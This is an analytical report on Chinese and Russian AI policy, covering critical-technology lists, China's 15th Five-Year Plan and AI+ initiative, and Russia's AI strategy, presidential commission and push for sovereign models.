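Chapter 5 lists "embodied" AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot, as a future industry alongside quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain–computer interfaces and 6G. The detailed entry calls for shared training environments, models that combine a "large brain" and a "small brain", and faster commercialisation of humanoid robots. It contains nothing on testing the robots or keeping people near them safe. The same box does address safety for other products, calling for "high-safety" batteries and defences against drones, and the chapter's main text promises stronger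 airworthiness certification for low-altitude flight.

Being on these lists brings money and buyers. The plan promises more funding for future industries and ways of sharing their risks (evidently financial ones), and it sets up research institutes and pilot zones for them. It also promises more government purchasing of products that Chinese firms developed themselves. The largest commitments are the national science and technology major projects, often called megaprojects. One in the series running to 2030 is on new-generation AI, and the plan calls for officials to launch the projects for 2035 early.

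China's export catalogue lists technologies that firms may not export and technologies that they may export only with a licence. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the licensed group, including interactive speech interfaces and personalised recommendation based on data analysis. The government lists technologies that it doesn't want to lose, but a listing doesn't fund their development or assign it to anyone.

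### Is a list of things to build the wrong place to look?

The omission of AI's dangers from a critical-technology list may be weak evidence of how a government treats them. These lists exist to promote technologies, and a list of promising medicines would not show whether a country had a drug regulator. Governments deal with dangers through laws, standards and inspections.

The objection is partly right, and Russian officials aren't necessarily indifferent to risk just because item 25 doesn't mention it. But lists of this kind often include protection against harm, which weakens the objection.

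| List | What the AI entry covers | Safety, testing or reliability of AI | Protection listed in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2011 | AI not named | None | Safe handling of radioactive waste |
| Russia, 2024 | Uses in the economy, social sphere and government | None named; "trusted" software is a separate item | Reducing the risk of natural and man-made emergencies |
| China, frontier fields, 2026 | Chips, software, models, algorithms, data | Interpretability; "AI data governance and security" | Defence against asteroids |
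| China, embodied AI, 2026 | Robots, their models and training | None | Safer batteries; defence against drones |
| United States, 2026 | Models, robots, autonomous systems and others | "Interpretability and control"; "Adversarial robustness and AI security" | Detection of pathogens and of chemical and nuclear weapons |

The clearest example is the nuclear entry in Russia's 2006 and 2011 lists, which put nuclear power, the fuel cycle and the safe handling of radioactive waste and spent fuel into one item. Unlike asteroids or floods, radioactive waste comes from the technology that the lists promote, so the item covered both nuclear power and ways to limit its harm. Item 25 could have done the same by ending with "and methods for testing and controlling them".

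The American list shows that this is possible for AI. The White House put "Interpretability and control" two lines below "Autonomous command and control", in a strategy about military and technological advantage. An army has its own reasons for wanting to control its autonomous systems, so the entry may not reflect a general concern about AI escaping its makers. A researcher working on how to stop or correct such systems can still cite it in a funding application.

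Decree 529 gives Russian researchers no line for AI safety, and Chinese researchers have at most a partial one, in the reference to interpretability. Safety research therefore has to seek funding under a general AI entry, where it competes with projects that have a customer and a sales forecast.

Both lists could change. Under Russian rules from October 2025, new entries come mainly from ministries' technology plans, and the Russian Academy of Sciences must also assess any cross-cutting technology. Technology for controlling autonomous AI would probably be easier to list as critical, because the criterion is importance to the economy, defence or state security. To list it as cross-cutting, supporters would have to show that it could create or change a market. In China, such an entry is easiest to add while officials are still drawing up the national list promised in the plan.

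## What China's plans ask of AI

What the Chinese state wants from AI has changed since 2017. Earlier plans treated AI mainly as a field of research in which China should catch up and then lead, while current plans treat it as a tool for every factory, hospital and government office to use.

### From research field to economic input

The State Council issued the *New Generation AI Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan opens by describing AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. It lists directions for development that include learning from big data, cooperation between people and machines, swarm intelligence and autonomous systems. It also sets goals for three dates.

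| Date | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major advances in theory; world-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

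The 2017 plan also called for AI in factories, hospitals and courts, so the later change was in emphasis. But the plan's milestones measured China's scientific standing and the size of its AI industry, not how many people or firms used AI.

The 14th Five-Year Plan (2021 to 2025) kept AI among the frontier research fields. It has a part on "Digital China", with chapters on the digital economy, digital society and digital government, but no chapter on AI.

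The AI+ initiative changed the emphasis of China's AI plans. The government announced it in 2024 and published the full policy in August 2025 as the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The policy covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its targets are for adoption of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered a "smart economy and smart society" by 2035.

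The policy's 90% target for 2030 applies to devices such as AI phones, computers, connected cars and wearables, and to agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) misread it as a target to integrate AI into 90% of China's economy. The policy doesn't specify what the figure is a percentage of, which could be people, firms or devices sold. A town might meet the target if nine in ten residents bought phones with a built-in AI assistant, even if the local cement works didn't use AI to run its kiln.

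Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes the numerical targets as aspirational in *China's next five-year bet on AI* and notes that some observers see them as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts. The targets are also not among the 15th Five-Year Plan's headline indicators.

### Computing power, algorithms and data

Most of the 15th plan's material on AI is in Part Four, which has three chapters. The first covers what AI developers need, the second covers where people should use AI, and the third covers data markets and regulation, including safety.

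The plan calls for clusters of data centres at national hubs and a national system that matches users with available computing power. Governments are to buy computing services, and small firms are to get them more cheaply. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China connects these measures to US export controls. Schaefer argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, but it can reduce waste in how the chips China already has are used. Many Chinese organisations run their own small data centres. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

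The plan promises only feasibility studies for the largest clusters, the kind a company would need to train a very large model.

On algorithms, the plan calls for cheaper ways to train and run models, and for work on agents, robots, swarms, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. It also calls for a system to evaluate what models can do.

The plan's section on data suggests that the planners want AI for specific sectors. Unlike a chatbot, which can learn a great deal from public web pages, a model that adjusts a steel furnace needs records that steel companies keep private. The plan therefore encourages companies to open up their data and calls for high-quality datasets in energy, transport, manufacturing, education, healthcare and finance. It also promises rules on data property rights and a way of setting prices, to give companies a reason to share.

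### The six fields of use

The second chapter includes a box on the six AI+ fields. The examples below come from EUCLERA's English version.

| Field | What the plan calls for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for scientific research; AI in quantum technology, life sciences and new materials |
| Industry | AI from design to operations; forecasting output from new energy; crop and livestock breeding; agents in finance and logistics |
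| Consumption | AI phones, computers and robots; apps for efficiency and companionship |
| People's well-being | AI tutors and health assistants; help with diagnosis in local clinics; robots for dangerous work |
| Governance | AI in market supervision, disaster relief, policing and environmental protection |
| Global cooperation | A World AI Cooperation Organization; open-source technology |

The box gives no figures, dates or responsible ministries. Elsewhere, the same plan sets targets of 500,000 base stations for an advanced form of 5G and about 110 gigawatts of working nuclear power capacity. Planners have counted base stations and power plants for decades, but there is no agreed way to measure how far AI has spread through a hospital. The planners left that problem to lower-level documents.

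The plan's tone also varies by field, encouraging faster adoption in industry than in government. It tells officials to "seize strategic advantages" in industrial uses of AI, but to introduce large language models into government work in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner".

### What "exploring pathways" could mean

The plan mentions general AI in half a sentence of its section on algorithms. The Chinese text released by Xinhua literally reads "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". EUCLERA's translators wrote "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese has no word for "actively". Chinese nouns also don't show whether there is one path or several, so the plural "pathways" is weak evidence that the plan means more than one.

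Some analysts take the phrase to mean AGI in the American sense. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The wording gives this reading some support, because Chinese researchers normally use the same term for AGI.

Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina collection, translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and thinks it refers to the uses of a tool, not to human-like intelligence. The plan uses the same adjective for large language models, which supports her reading.

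The verb "explore" may be more informative than the noun, because it gives researchers official approval to work on general AI without committing the state to a method or a date. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, similarly considers the framing deliberately cautious. Costigan points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. This reading of "explore" holds whichever translation is right, and it fits the plan's tentative approach to very large computing clusters.

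The plan also calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to be developed side by side, which is a sensible hedge. If general models become good enough to run a steelworks with little adaptation, much of the money spent on specialised steel models will have been wasted. If general models stop improving, or China can't get enough chips to train them, the specialised ones will still be useful. Supporting both suggests that the planners have not decided which outcome to expect. The AI+ policy likewise supports "multi-path technology exploration", and Concordia AI concludes that Beijing is not relying only on larger models.

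General AI therefore has official approval, but so far the plan includes no programme for it. A funded national project with a deadline, or a decision to build one of the very large clusters, would be much stronger evidence of a state drive for AGI than another mention of the term.

### Ten trillion yuan, and the people who may lose their jobs

In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, who heads the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, cited a projection that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan in output by 2030. Yan (2026) converts this to $1.47 trillion in *15th Five-Year Plan*, a China Daily report. The State Council set the same target for 2030 in its 2017 plan, before ChatGPT existed. Officials may have made a new forecast that happened to match, or they may have repeated the old goal.

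The number depends heavily on which industries count as "AI-related". It also can't be read as a share of China's gross domestic product (GDP), which passed 140 trillion yuan in 2025. Industrial output can include a chip's value twice, when the chipmaker sells it and when a server company sells the finished machine, while GDP includes only the value added at each step. The plan's indicator for core digital industries does use value added. It puts these industries at 12.5% of GDP in 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024, but they include much besides AI, such as telecommunications and cloud services.

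Of AI's potential harms, the plan addresses job losses in the most practical detail. It calls for surveys to track AI's effect on employment, along with retraining and help for people who need to change jobs. Officials are to assess how major policies and projects affect employment, and to improve the system for preventing large-scale unemployment. The plan also has an anticipatory indicator for urban unemployment, which is to stay below 5.5%. According to Concordia AI, the government has announced a separate policy document on AI and employment.

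The planners also hope that AI will create jobs. The AI+ policy tells officials to steer innovation towards fields that could employ many people, and to use AI agents where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. Gruzer (2026), in *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan*, agrees that robots could ease the labour shortages of an ageing population, but warns that they could displace workers before new jobs appear, which would worsen youth unemployment.

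The two aims conflict, and so far the targets favour adoption. A ministry can report how many AI agents it has helped factories install, but no headline target covers how many of the affected workers find other jobs. Large job losses would eventually show up in the unemployment rate, but that rate wouldn't show whether AI caused them.

### Why one count finds 30 mentions and another 52

Observers have gauged AI's importance in the plan by counting how often it is mentioned, and their counts differ widely. Concordia AI counted 30 mentions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing for DigiChina, counted 52, compared with six in the 14th plan. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* found more than 50 in the draft.

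The boxes are the most likely explanation. In one online copy of the Chinese text, they are images, so a search for the Chinese term for AI misses any mentions in them. The running text of the first 46 chapters contains the term exactly 30 times. The AI+ box has 21 mentions in EUCLERA's English version, and a few other boxes add more, which brings the total to just over 50.

Neither number measures commitment well. Six of the mentions in the AI+ box are the headings of the six fields. A sentence about university courses in AI counts as much as the order to implement the whole AI+ initiative. An English search for "AI" also misses the planned brain-inspired general intelligence system, because that phrase doesn't contain the abbreviation.

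The rise from six mentions to 52 shows that planners now pay AI much more attention, but not how much money they will spend on it or whether they are more interested in its benefits or its dangers.

### How a sentence reaches a factory

In manufacturing, China's plans turn a general instruction into a set of tasks. The AI+ policy of August 2025 calls for AI in every phase of industry, "including design, pilot testing, production, service, and operation". The NDRC is responsible for coordination, and ministries and local governments must adapt the policy to their own conditions.

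Four months later, eight central bodies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) turned this into a programme. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets goals for 2027:

- extensive use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
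- 500 typical uses that other firms can copy
- 1,000 benchmark enterprises

An appendix covers individual industries in enough detail that an engineer could begin to write a specification. For cement, it calls for models that control kiln firing and predict the strength of clinker, the material ground into cement. For textiles, it calls for systems that monitor yarn tension to the micron and repair flaws.

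The MIIT document also lists ways to fund the work but gives no total. Local governments may give firms vouchers for computing power and AI models. A national AI investment fund is to attract other investors, and ministries are to draw on existing funding channels. State-owned companies are to provide places to try the technology at scale. Other ministries have similar programmes under AI+, including one for energy that CSET translated and the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*.

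The eight bodies finished the manufacturing document in December 2025, before the legislature adopted the 15th plan. The plan gives this work, already under way, national priority until 2030 and makes it part of how the Party supervises officials. Provinces must submit their development plans to the national planning authorities, which check that they fit the national plan. Regions and departments must include their progress on the national plan in their work reports to the Party's Central Committee.

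This pressure works, though not always as the planners intend. Schaefer describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. The 15th plan's call for "orderly" construction is partly an attempt to stop this. The goal of 1,000 industrial agents could lead to the same behaviour, because officials can count an agent when a factory installs it without learning whether anyone still uses it a year later. Arcesati suggests that growth in output per worker in each industry would be a better test than the number of robots deployed.

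Private companies often act before any official orders them to. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management told DigiChina that subsidies and procurement rules make it cheapest for firms to do what the state wants. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final because public customers already required it in practice.

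### An all-in bet or a cautious one?

Arcesati, writing shortly before the plan was adopted, described China's approach as an "all-in embrace" of AI, driven by a belief that technology can solve problems from ageing to climate change. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing for DigiChina after the plan's release, called AI "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". This approach has financial backing. Gruzer reports a state venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan for AI, robotics and other new technologies, and Triolo notes that some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%.

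In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, Chen (2026) calls the same plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". According to a summary published with Chen's commentary, this is because the government fears disruption to the labour market and prefers to fund industrial automation over cutting-edge research. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* also describes more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy than on frontier research.

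China's plan promises "extraordinary measures" for weak points such as chips, not for the frontier fields that include AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported the promise as a pledge to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, so it is weaker evidence for the all-in view than it looks. The Chinese text does use the same adjective for AI in the chapter on education, but there it describes the expansion of university courses.

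Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what betting on AI means. The plan bets heavily on using AI, and is extremely ambitious about how many parts of society should depend on it by 2030. It bets much less on general AI, which gets half a sentence, and it offers the largest clusters only a feasibility study, so it looks modest to readers who have in mind the American companies racing to build AGI.

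China's plans are cautious about general AI, but they still promote autonomous systems. The AI+ policy calls for wide use of agents within five years, and the manufacturing programme calls for agents to make decisions inside factories. People could lose control of such systems even if nobody ever builds an AGI. This could happen with an agent that schedules production across hundreds of plants if it has enough access and too few people can step in when it goes wrong.

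### Since March 2026

Most of the visible progress since the plan's adoption has been further plans. On 31 July 2026 the government of Chongqing, a municipality of about 32 million people, issued an AI development plan for 2026 to 2030. It repeats the national target of over 90% adoption for AI devices and agents. It also sets a target of over 250 billion yuan by 2030 for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy".

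Chongqing's figure for its "intelligent economy" is a quarter of what the State Council's 2017 plan expected from the whole country's core AI industry in the same year. "Intelligent economy" probably covers many more businesses than "AI industry" did in 2017, though Chongqing may instead expect extraordinary growth. Such local totals can grow simply because officials relabel existing companies.

Chongqing's planning commission has drafted a separate AI+ plan and asked for comments. Its sections on industry, city government, livelihoods, consumption and science closely follow the national fields, and another covers monitoring and evaluation. That section could be the most useful if it specifies how to measure adoption, because a city that copies the 90% target still has to define what the percentage measures.

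The goals for 2027 will be the first real test of these plans. MIIT should be able to count its 1,000 agents and 500 typical uses fairly easily, but meeting the 70% adoption target will mean little unless the government explains how it calculated adoption. The 15th plan also requires a mid-term evaluation, which the government must report to the legislature's Standing Committee after the Party leadership approves it.

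## What Russia's strategy and national projects ask of AI

Russia, like China, has moved from treating AI mainly as a field of research to wanting it used throughout the economy. Much of what its planners ask for reflects their worries about foreign governments restricting Russia's access to AI technology and about a shortage of workers. Since late 2025 the Kremlin has also been reorganizing how it carries out the National AI Strategy, and President Putin has now proposed renewing the strategy.

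### From open science to "unfriendly" states

Parts of Russia's 2019 AI strategy read like a plan for joining an international field. *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), CSET's English translation of the full text, calls for Russian specialists to create open-source libraries (freely shared collections of code) for developers around the world (point 35). Russia is also to recruit leading foreign experts (point 47) and win a significant share of the global AI market (point 12). Technological sovereignty is one of the strategy's seven principles, but it requires only the "necessary level" of self-sufficiency (point 19).

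The strategy also makes strong AI an aim of basic research (point 30), though it gives no date or funding amount. This is a more explicit commitment than the Chinese plan's, which mentions exploring general AI in half a sentence. Point 30 also lists programs that break a difficult task into parts and find solutions on their own, which is close to what companies now sell as AI agents.

The strategy's boldest dated promises concern hardware. Russia was to develop microprocessors as fast and energy-efficient as the best foreign ones by 2024 (point 43) and have them in wide use at home and abroad by 2030 (point 44). Many of the other goals were loosely defined. One sign of success, for example, was simply an increase in the number of organisations using AI (point 28).

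CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019) criticised the strategy's lack of concrete deadlines, budget and enforcement, and noted that it did not name the head of the commission responsible for it. The complaint about deadlines seems too broad given the hardware dates, but the worry about delivery was justified. Putin had told the government to approve a federal project on AI by 15 December 2019, but it was approved in 2021, according to the *National strategy* page of Russia's national AI portal.

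By November 2023 Putin's tone had changed. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly* reported that he called the "monopolistic dominance" of foreign AI in Russia unacceptable and promised a much more ambitious strategy that would fund supercomputers and education and focus on generative AI. Decree 124 amended the existing strategy on 15 February 2024.

DataGuidance's *Russia*, a legal news item, lists four definitions in the decree as new: dataset, AI model, large generative model and strong AI. The 2019 text already defined a dataset and described strong AI, so only the terms for models are new. That text described AI as a set of "technological solutions" such as computer vision and speech recognition. By 2024 the drafters needed a term for a single large system that can generate many kinds of content. Once the strategy defines such systems, officials can fund them, count them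 and require that they be Russian.

The amendment also gave new reasons for acting. TASS, Russia's state news agency, reported that the decree cites "unfair competition on the part of unfriendly foreign countries" as the cause of restricted access to AI technology. "Unfriendly" is the official Russian label for states that have imposed or joined sanctions against Russia. The decree also lists domestic problems, including too little computing capacity, underdeveloped Russian AI products and a lack of skilled staff. The 2019 version emphasized advantages more, such as Russian victories in mathematics olympiads and good mobile networks.

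Finally, the amended strategy has numbers.

| Indicator | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to GDP | 0.2 trillion roubles | 11.2 trillion roubles |
| Annual services for developing and running AI | 12 billion roubles | At least 60 billion roubles |

The first row comes from Gateway to Russia's *How AI is developing in Russia*, which also gives a target of having up to 95% of economic sectors ready for AI by 2030. The second comes from TASS. The services grow fivefold, while the contribution to GDP grows 56-fold. Planners evidently expect most of the benefit to come from banks, factories and ministries that use AI, and little from the companies that sell it.

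### Where the 11.2 trillion roubles came from

The figure predates the decree. In September 2023 the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko gave reporters a forecast that mass adoption of AI would add 11.2 trillion roubles to GDP "total by 2030". TASS's *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln* reported that the forecast assumed the strategy would be carried out "with maximum investments over 5 years", so it described a favourable case. Officials later repeated the number without this condition. By November 2025, Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* described more than 11 trillion roubles as a goal of the strategy.

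The word "total" could mean the extra output in 2030 alone or the sum of the extra output in every year until then. Spread evenly over the eight years from 2023 to 2030, 11.2 trillion roubles would be 1.4 trillion a year, a far more modest achievement. In TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*, Chernyshenko said in May 2024 that the effect had "already amounted to" more than 1 trillion roubles and should exceed 11 trillion by 2030. His remark fits a running total slightly better, because if the 1 trillion was a yearly figure, AI's contribution had grown fivefold in less than two years.

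Official figures for 2022 are also hard to reconcile. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin put the Russian AI market that year at almost 650 billion roubles, according to a longer version of the September 2023 story. That is more than three times AI's supposed contribution to the whole economy and over 50 times the strategy's figure for AI services. The market figure may include computers, or any product that uses some AI. An official who wants to show progress can choose among several definitions.

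Measuring the contribution would be difficult even with a single definition. Suppose a steelmaker installs a model that predicts furnace failures, and the company's profit rises by a billion roubles in a year when steel prices also rise. To say how much the model added, someone has to estimate what the profit would have been without it. The company's managers are best placed to make that estimate, but they chose to buy the model and may therefore overstate its effect.

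The government relies partly on such people. According to HSE, in August 2024 it began surveying organisations and executive authorities on how far they had introduced AI, and planned to use the answers to calculate the strategy's indicators. Such a survey can show fairly well how many organisations use AI, but it is much less suited to measuring how much richer AI has made the country.

### From strategy to budget

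Russia funds the strategy's aims through federal projects, which have their own budgets and managers and are part of larger national projects. The first federal project on AI belonged to the Digital Economy programme. Since 2025, AI has been part of that programme's successor, the national project Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State.

The national AI portal gives the first federal project's funding as 24.1 billion roubles from the budget (about $250 million at the September 2023 exchange rate) and 5.1 billion from other sources. In September 2023, Mishustin said the federal government would spend 5.2 billion roubles (about $54 million) on developing AI in 2024.

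The 24.1 billion is about 0.2% of the expected return of 11.2 trillion. That does not make the forecast absurd, because it assumed that state-owned companies and private firms would also invest as much as possible. But the 2030 target therefore depends mainly on spending that the federal AI project does not control.

Rankings put some pressure on the people who do control it, because a low rank is embarrassing for a rector or an agency head. The *Operational headquarters* page of the national AI portal reports that officials have calculated an "Intellectual Maturity Index" for the first time and ranked universities by how well they train AI specialists. They have also created an award for scientists, entrepreneurs and public employees from the regions. The page mentions no penalty for a low rank.

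### The president's commission

KKMP's *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Putin told the government and the Presidential Administration to create a headquarters to manage the AI industry. He said the government's existing analytical centre for AI, under the digital ministry, lacked the administrative resources to do this. He was speaking at AI Journey, an annual conference held by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of its main AI developers.

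The result was a presidential commission, created in February 2026. Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* names two co-chairs: Dmitry Grigorenko, then a deputy prime minister, and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the Presidential Administration. The other members it names include:

- the ministers of defence, finance, economic development and digital development
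- the director of the FSB, the domestic security service
- Alexey Dyumin, a presidential aide and former bodyguard of Putin's
- German Gref, the head of Sberbank
- Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former executive of Yandex, Russia's leading search company

The commission coordinates federal agencies, the central bank and regional governments, and its mandate also covers AI's risks. Regional leaders had until 1 June 2026 to set up similar commissions.

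The membership solves the problem Putin described, because a finance minister who has agreed to a decision in the commission will find it hard to refuse the money later. It also gives two companies a say in policies they could profit from. Nobody on Meduza's list represents the Russian Academy of Sciences or the science ministry, although the 2019 strategy made scientific research its first objective.

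In April 2026 Putin held a Kremlin meeting on AI in defence and the economy. According to Business Magazine, AI is to be in all key sectors by 2030, from industry and logistics to education and government, and heads of ministries must report regularly on their progress. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) adds that agencies are to replace paper reports with public demonstrations of their algorithms. A demonstration is harder to fake than a report, but it usually shows a system working on examples its makers chose.

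The commission first met on 15 May 2026. According to the Kremlin, it discussed how to sell Russian AI abroad and made some practical decisions on this. It also reviewed work on a national plan for introducing AI from 2027 to 2030, which Putin had ordered on 3 January. The next session, due in June, took place in mid-July. The Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) shows that the head of Wildberries, a large online marketplace, joined the ministers there.

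### A plan with 170 indicators

The national plan for 2027 to 2030 is the most detailed attempt so far to turn the strategy into tasks. Agencies and organisations proposed more than 500 indicators, which officials combined into larger projects. In July Grigorenko said that the indicators covered 19 sectors, "from finance and public administration to tourism and agriculture", and that more than 350 agencies and organisations were taking part in the discussion. According to the Russian government's account of the session (2026), the drafters emphasised real effects such as growth in profit and revenue.

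By 30 September the list had settled at more than 170 project indicators in 16 sectors, and 32 agencies were responsible for meeting them. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the government's newspaper, reported that the plan would also track how far AI had spread in each sector and nationally. One part of the plan lists rules and procedures to change because they slow AI down, such as limits on data access and obstacles to building infrastructure. Another sets out support for developers and companies that adopt AI.

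Companies were involved in both parts. Working groups that included the AI industry drew up the list of rules to change. In June the business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that the working group on support measures would be based at Digital Economy, a non-profit that links the state with technology firms.

On paper, this plan is more specific than the 2019 strategy about who must act, by which year, and how superiors will judge the result. It also avoids a weakness of China's manufacturing programme, which counts installed agents, because a Russian ministry would have to show that AI had raised profits or revenue. But a ministry under pressure to show such gains can attribute profits to AI that came from higher prices or cheaper loans. The official accounts mention no indicator for how often AI systems fail and no total cost.

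On 8 October, Grigorenko expected the government to adopt the plan, with about 170 measures, by the end of the month, according to Vedomosti. He left the government that month (Kommersant, 2026), and on 26 November President Putin was still proposing to "approve a national action plan". Unless Putin meant a different document, the government had missed the October deadline.

On 26 November Putin made Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko co-chair of the presidential commission in place of Grigorenko, the state news service Vesti (2026) reported. Chernyshenko also took over the government's subcommission on AI, which had been reviewing the plan's indicators, according to Life.ru (2026). His office published the forecast of 11.2 trillion roubles, and he must now help to meet it.

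### What Putin proposed for 2036

At the 2026 AI Journey conference on the same day, Putin proposed "to update the national artificial intelligence strategy of Russia, designed to run until 2036" and to approve a national action plan (RT's Russian service, 2026).

Putin's sentence is ambiguous, but he most likely meant that the new version of the strategy should run to 2036. Read literally, the sentence describes a strategy that already runs to 2036, whereas the one in force ends in 2030. A 2036 end date would match the Kremlin's decree on national goals, *О национальных целях развития Российской Федерации на период до 2030 года* (2024), which covers the period to 2030 and looks ahead to 2036. The online newspaper Vek (2026) attached 2036 to the action plan in its headline, although in Putin's sentence the year belongs to the strategy.

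No renewed strategy appears to have been published by early December 2026, but the proposal indicates what Putin wants from one. He said that AI had reached a qualitatively new level of autonomy and that having the newest generation of it would not by itself guarantee technological superiority. He said that to lead, a country must get people and autonomous systems working together smoothly, and reorganise management, production and social services for that purpose. He also wants AI adopted on a mass scale, in every part of the economy and of people's lives.

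Demography explains much of the urgency, because Russia has too few workers. Putin spoke of AI agents becoming participants in business and public life, in what he called an "agent economy". In 2019 the strategy listed the automation of routine operations as one use of AI among several. A country that relies on agents to fill jobs it cannot staff will find it hard to switch them off, which makes the speech's brief call to protect critical infrastructure from AI incidents more important.

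If the new strategy appears by February 2027, it will be the first revision to follow the original rule of amending the strategy every three years.

### What makes a model "sovereign"

Officials now describe almost everything in Russian AI as "sovereign". Putin gave the clearest test of what that means in November 2025, when he said that national language models, both large ones and small ones for particular industries, "must be trained and fully controlled by Russian specialists at all stages", including checking the finished product. "Controlled" here means mainly that no foreigners take part in the work, though engineers who trained and checked a model themselves may also find it easier to correct.

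A hospital that wants an AI system to summarise patients' records could get one in several ways, which would leave the hospital dependent on foreigners to different degrees.

| Arrangement | What foreigners could still cut off | Does it pass the 2025 test? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign AI service used over the internet | The whole service, at once | No |
| A foreign model downloaded to Russian servers | New versions and repairs | No, since foreigners trained it |
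| A model trained in Russia on imported chips with foreign code libraries | New chips, spare parts and updates | Yes for the model, but not for what it runs on |
| A model trained in Russia on Russian chips with Russian code | Possibly the tools for making the chips | Yes |

The requirements have shifted towards computing infrastructure and domestically developed models. In the same 2025 speech, Putin named a second area of work, covering electronic components, data centres and computing power with a stable energy supply. At the April 2026 meeting, the demand was for a full Russian cycle of developing and training foundation models, the large general models on which developers build other products, "without regard to foreign algorithm libraries". In 2019, by contrast, the strategy called for Russians to help build libraries for everyone.

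Russia seeks sovereignty in AI because it fears that others could cut off the technology it relies on. In November 2026 Putin said that Russia must not end up in a situation where somebody presses a button and everything stops working, which is a reasonable concern for a country under sanctions. But a Russian developer could often get a better model sooner by adapting a free foreign one than by building its own. Putin acknowledged that advanced foundation models keep getting more expensive, but said Russia would go on developing its own.

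On 8 July 2026 the State Duma passed a framework law on AI that defines sovereign models and sets official statuses for developers, Kommersant reported. The law leaves much to later rules, which may decide whether a company can adapt a foreign model and still call the result sovereign.

At the November 2026 conference, Putin also proposed that smartphones should offer their owners a choice of AI apps, according to Vedomosti. This would presumably help Russian assistants compete with those installed by phone makers. It would cost much less than building chips, and it addresses a different weakness, since a sovereign model gives the country little independence if nobody uses it.

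### Ambitions and resources

The best evidence on Russia's resources comes from Putin's November 2026 speech, in which he called shortages of electricity and difficulties with electronic components a "bottleneck" for AI. The 2019 strategy had promised competitive Russian microprocessors by 2024. That target has almost certainly been missed, because components would hardly be a bottleneck two years later if Russia had these microprocessors in quantity.

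Electricity is a problem for Russia's data centres even though the country is a large energy exporter, because each data centre needs a reliable power connection at its site. Putin has proposed a scheme for the state and private investors to build data centres together quickly. Existing data centres are also at risk in wartime. According to a Vedomosti headline, Yandex was answering questions in October 2026 about restoring a data centre after attacks.

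Putin said that AI needs colossal investment with no guarantee of a return, and that banks must take this into account. The forecast of 11.2 trillion roubles assumed maximum investment, so cautious lending would put it at risk.

Outside observers have reported the same shortages for some time. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's AI ambitions may hit the wall* (2024) warned that a lack of investment, equipment and staff could stop the amended strategy. *The Kremlin* (2026), published in August by the Indian foreign policy institute Gateway House, counted 38 Russian AI companies and noted that the state still funds start-ups despite sanctions and the departure of skilled people after the invasion of Ukraine.

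The official accounts of the commission's sessions and of the November speech give no figures for how much computing power Russia has or how many AI chips it can buy. The Kremlin reported from the May session that products of Sberbank and Yandex "are among the best in the world", but it cited no test or ranking. This is therefore weak evidence of the quality of Russia's models, particularly as the head of Sberbank sits on the commission.

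### Catching up, or leading in another way?

Russia's planning documents suggest that the country is trying to catch up. The 2019 strategy describes its success as a condition for Russia's "entry into the group of world leaders" (point 17), which implies that Russia was outside the group. Its chip target was only to match foreign products. The 2024 amendment is largely a response to technologies that American companies developed first. China's 2017 plan, by contrast, aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030.

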